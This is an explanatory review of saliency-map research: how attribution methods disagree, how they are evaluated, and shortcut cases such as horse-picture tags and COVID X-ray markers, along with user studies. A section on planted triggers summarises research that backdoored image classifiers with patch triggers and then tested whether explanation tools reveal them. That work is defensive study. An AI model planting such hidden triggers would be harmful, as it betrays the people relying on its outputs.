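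Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures, such as the share of the top features that two maps have in common. They compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed on tables, text and images. They also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

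Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. One may measure sensitivity and the other contribution, as in the savings example, or they may use different baselines or divide interactions differently. A data scientist can resolve some conflicts by working out what each method measures and choosing the one that fits the question. Several methods give identical results in ReLU networks without biases, so agreement does not prove that they are correct.

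### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts does this prediction depend on? | Deletion, comprehensiveness | The network may react to the replacement |
| Which parts are enough for this prediction? | Insertion, sufficiency | Most of the input is missing at the start |
| Do the scores predict the effects of changes? | Infidelity, Sensitivity-n | The result depends on which changes are tested |
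| Which pixels carry information about the class? | ROAR | It tests new models and favours compact areas |
| Why this class and not that one? | Change in the difference between two classes | Someone has to choose the rival class |
| Does the map match what an expert would mark? | Pointing game, share of score inside the region | It does not test what the model uses |

Randomization tests check only whether a map depends on the trained weights. In tests that remove features, removing them in random order with the same kind of replacement shows how much of the effect comes from damaging the input. Repeating the test with a different kind of replacement shows whether the result is stable.

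When two measures are equally sound, the purpose of the explanation can determine which one to use. Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that selects the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value gives each of the two interacting factors 2 points, so a notice with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed ones.

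If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors or improve their chances, a test that changes one factor at a time exposes this problem. But, like all single removals, the test shows no effect for either of two bad factors when one alone is enough for a penalty, because changing one leaves the other in place.

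## Do saliency maps help people find out how a model decides?

Saliency maps have helped researchers discover faults that nobody suspected. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues found that an image classifier recognised many horse pictures by a copyright tag in the corner (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to subtle facial expressions, and he could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

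### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises an image's local patterns in a long list of numbers and classifies the list. Both recognised horses accurately, but for some pictures the network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

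The researchers used the maps to choose what to test, then edited the pictures. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident that it was looking at a horse, but hardly affected the deep network. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the maps, because Clark and colleagues found that a watermark can score highly even in networks that never learned to link it to a class.

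Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped them automatically. Their method, spectral relevance analysis, computes a map for every picture of a class and clusters similar maps. A person then interprets the clusters. The method found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding scenery.

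The same analysis found a fault in the deep network. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The evidence was in the maps, but the researchers had missed it when they earlier inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye.

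### COVID-19 and the markers on X-rays

In a medical example, a drop in accuracy first raised suspicion, and saliency maps helped explain the drop. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any consistent difference between the sources helped to predict the diagnosis.

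The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, and it persisted when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the two sources. To test their importance, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. Adding the marker typical of positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and adding the other lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge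 of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

Image generators also revealed the markers. The researchers had trained them to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa, and the generators often added or removed markers. Testing the detector at another hospital might not have revealed every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of hospitals, so a detector could rely on these without losing accuracy at the second set.

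A map is of limited help with shortcuts of this kind because it shows where in the image a network found information, but not what it found. A highlighted diaphragm could mean that the network picked up signs of disease there or signs of how the patient was standing. DeGrave and colleagues favoured the second explanation because radiologists do not usually look at the diaphragm for signs of COVID-19.

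### Faults that the user does not suspect

Successful discoveries do not show how often maps miss a fault or suggest one that doesn't exist. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured this by planting faults. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees, and name dog breeds. In some training sets, they marked one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

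They checked each network's behaviour by adding the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal changed its prediction to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. They then used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, to measure how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the signal. The table gives the average results for pictures with the tag.

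| Task and network | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, sound | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, sound | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The maps matched the tag fairly well when the network relied on it, but often nearly as well when it did not. For dog breeds, the raw gradient matched the tag better in the sound networks, which did not rely on the tag, than in those that did. Someone who saw the tag highlighted in one of these maps could easily have rejected a sound network.

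The similarity measure may exaggerate the false alarms. It counts matching dark areas as agreement, and the ideal map for a small tag is almost entirely dark, so a mostly dark map can score well wherever its few bright pixels are. The scores may instead be too low for the blurred background, which covers much more of the picture. The faulty bone-age networks scored only 0.13 to 0.21 there. However, a blur would be hard to recognise even in an accurate map, because a highlighted background does not show that its sharpness mattered.

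If none of the pictures a developer examines contains the tag, no map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of faulty and sound networks on pictures without the tag. For bone age, the similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods. They judged that none of the methods could conclusively reveal an unknown signal. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, but a difference between two noisy maps does not identify the missing tag, and a developer usually has no sound network for comparison.

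They then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible false signals but not the other. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and some saw only the model's predictions. Others saw either the training images that had most influenced a prediction or concept scores, which measure how sensitive a class score is to something the user chose in advance, such as a tag. The table gives the median ratings.

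| Information shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People who saw maps gave the faulty model a 3, in the middle of the scale, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. Warning people who had maps did not change their median rating of the faulty model. Only those who had both a warning and concept scores rejected it, probably because a concept score names the tag, so users don't have to find it in a heat map.

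Lapuschkin and colleagues had several advantages that may explain why their discovery of the horse tag, which nobody had suspected, seems to conflict with these results. Many of the horse pictures contained the tag, the tag was far from the horse, and they had a second classifier whose maps looked normal. They were also experts in reading maps, and they could edit the pictures to test their suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues' participants only rated the model, and a quarter of them had no familiarity with machine learning.

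They advise using saliency maps to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, by computing maps for the class associated with the signal on pictures that contain it. Because their own results include false alarms, a developer would still need to remove the signal and check whether the prediction changes. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown signals.

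### Planted triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault planted in a network so that a particular trigger causes a particular wrong answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted several in image classifiers by adding small patches to one in 3,000 training pictures and changing those pictures' labels. For example, a smiley face made a network answer "bullfrog" for any picture, and a green star made it mistake a wallet for an orangutan. The four patch triggers worked on 92% to 98% of test pictures.

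They then tested whether saliency maps highlighted the trigger in pictures that contained it. They applied 16 methods to two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, with 100 pictures, and computed the correlation between each map and the trigger's location. They used an edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion consistently did better than it. The raw gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten, including integrated gradients and LRP, did not.

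This is a poor result for an easy task, since networks usually learn trojans more strongly than ordinary faults, as Casper and colleagues note. But the correlation weights every pixel of the patch equally. If a network recognises the smiley face by its mouth, an accurate map would highlight only the mouth and get a lower score. Occlusion has an advantage here because it removes whole blocks, and the triggers were blocks too. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works less well for very small features, very large ones and combinations of features.

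Saliency maps for language models can also fail such tests. In an experiment described in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones. Only the articles carried information about the label, and the model learned to classify over 97% of the reviews correctly. Attention weights are sometimes used as a saliency map, but the articles received just 8.6% of the model's attention, hardly more than their 7.9% share of the words. By the time the model applies these weights, the vector for a neighbouring word may already contain information about the article.

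A developer may have no pictures that contain the trigger, so Casper and colleagues also tested nine methods that generate pictures of possible triggers from the network itself. They asked 1,000 people to identify the real trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw the results of each method, and another 100 saw the results of all nine. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People did much better than that with the best individual methods, but no individual method helped them choose correctly more than half the time on average.

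### Judging and predicting a model's answers

Most users want to know whether to trust a particular answer or what the model will do next, rather than to find a hidden fault. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested whether maps help people classify ordinary photographs and dog breeds. Overall, the maps were no more useful than showing people the most similar training images. On dog breeds, people who used the AI with maps did worse than the AI alone.

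The maps may not be the only reason for the result of that last comparison, since people who know little about dog breeds may overrule correct answers whatever they see. But even an accurate map might not help, because a network can rely on a dog's face both when it names the breed correctly and when it confuses it with a similar one. The map would be right in both cases without showing which answer to trust. Similar training images, by contrast, give the user something to compare the dog with.

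The usefulness of maps also depends on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,150 people to test how well maps helped them understand a model in three realistic situations. The benefit varied widely between the situations. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) summarise the results in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, reporting that Grad-CAM maps helped people predict the answers of one classifier but not of the other two.

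Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME. They analysed results from 166 people, mostly with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw three pictures from one class and the map for each. They estimated what share of that class the network, a ResNet-50, would classify correctly, then predicted whether it would be right about each of six more pictures.

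| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | **18.1** | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | **37%** | 39% | 40% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.13 | **0.07** | 0.13 |
| Share of the score inside the object's box | 0.39 | **0.44** | 0.41 |

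People with Grad-CAM maps estimated the accuracy significantly better than the other two groups. They also made significantly better predictions about single pictures than the LIME group, but not significantly better ones than the guided backpropagation group. Yet guided backpropagation did best on four of the seven automatic measures that Kares and colleagues used, including two not in the table. Its maps had also hardly changed when researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers. The participants did not notice these differences, and trust and satisfaction were about the same in all three groups.

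People's estimates also weren't reliably more accurate when the automatic scores were better. Among people who saw LIME maps, for example, estimates were more accurate when deletion scores were better but less accurate when insertion scores were better. These comparisons rest on only 12 classes, so they may partly reflect which classes were easy to judge, but they agree with earlier results. Nguyen and colleagues found that automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the AI performed together, and Kares and colleagues report that Colin's team found no link between faithfulness scores and people's ability to predict a classifier's answers.

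The study had no group without maps, so it shows which maps were more useful but not whether any map was better than none. The error rates are not encouraging. ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly, so if the pictures in the study were typical, someone who always predicted that the model would answer correctly would have been wrong only about 25% of the time.

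Such results may have causes other than unfaithful maps. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people had difficulty finding the mistakes of linear models that predicted house prices, even when they could see the model's weights, which describe a linear model exactly.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

A 2022 chest X-ray benchmark, led by Rajpurkar, Lungren and Saporta, tested whether saliency maps show where the disease is. It covered seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion. According to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, the researchers used three network architectures and trained 30 networks for each combination of method and architecture. Two experienced radiologists outlined the signs of ten conditions, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Three other radiologists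 outlined these signs on the same X-rays, so the researchers could measure how closely human experts agree.

Grad-CAM came closest to the reference outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. The maps' overlap was 24% worse on average. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes. Rajpurkar concluded that saliency maps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions". *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Arun and colleagues also called for closer scrutiny after testing eight methods on X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs.

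The benchmark is good evidence that doctors should not use these maps to locate disease. It is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the networks, because networks may use different features from the ones people use, as *AttributionLab* (2023) notes. For example, an accurate map of DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 detectors would highlight the side markers, far from anything a radiologist would outline.

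Some of the benchmark's results suggest that both the maps and the networks were at fault. Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to trace a small or irregular abnormality, even if the network recognised it perfectly. But Grad-CAM also matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, so the network may not have relied on the abnormality in the uncertain cases. Covering the outlined area and running the network again could help to show whether the map or the network was at fault. If the score drops sharply even though the map left that area out, the map probably missed something the network used. If the score stays the same, the network may have been using something else, and the doctor has more reason to doubt the diagnosis than the map.
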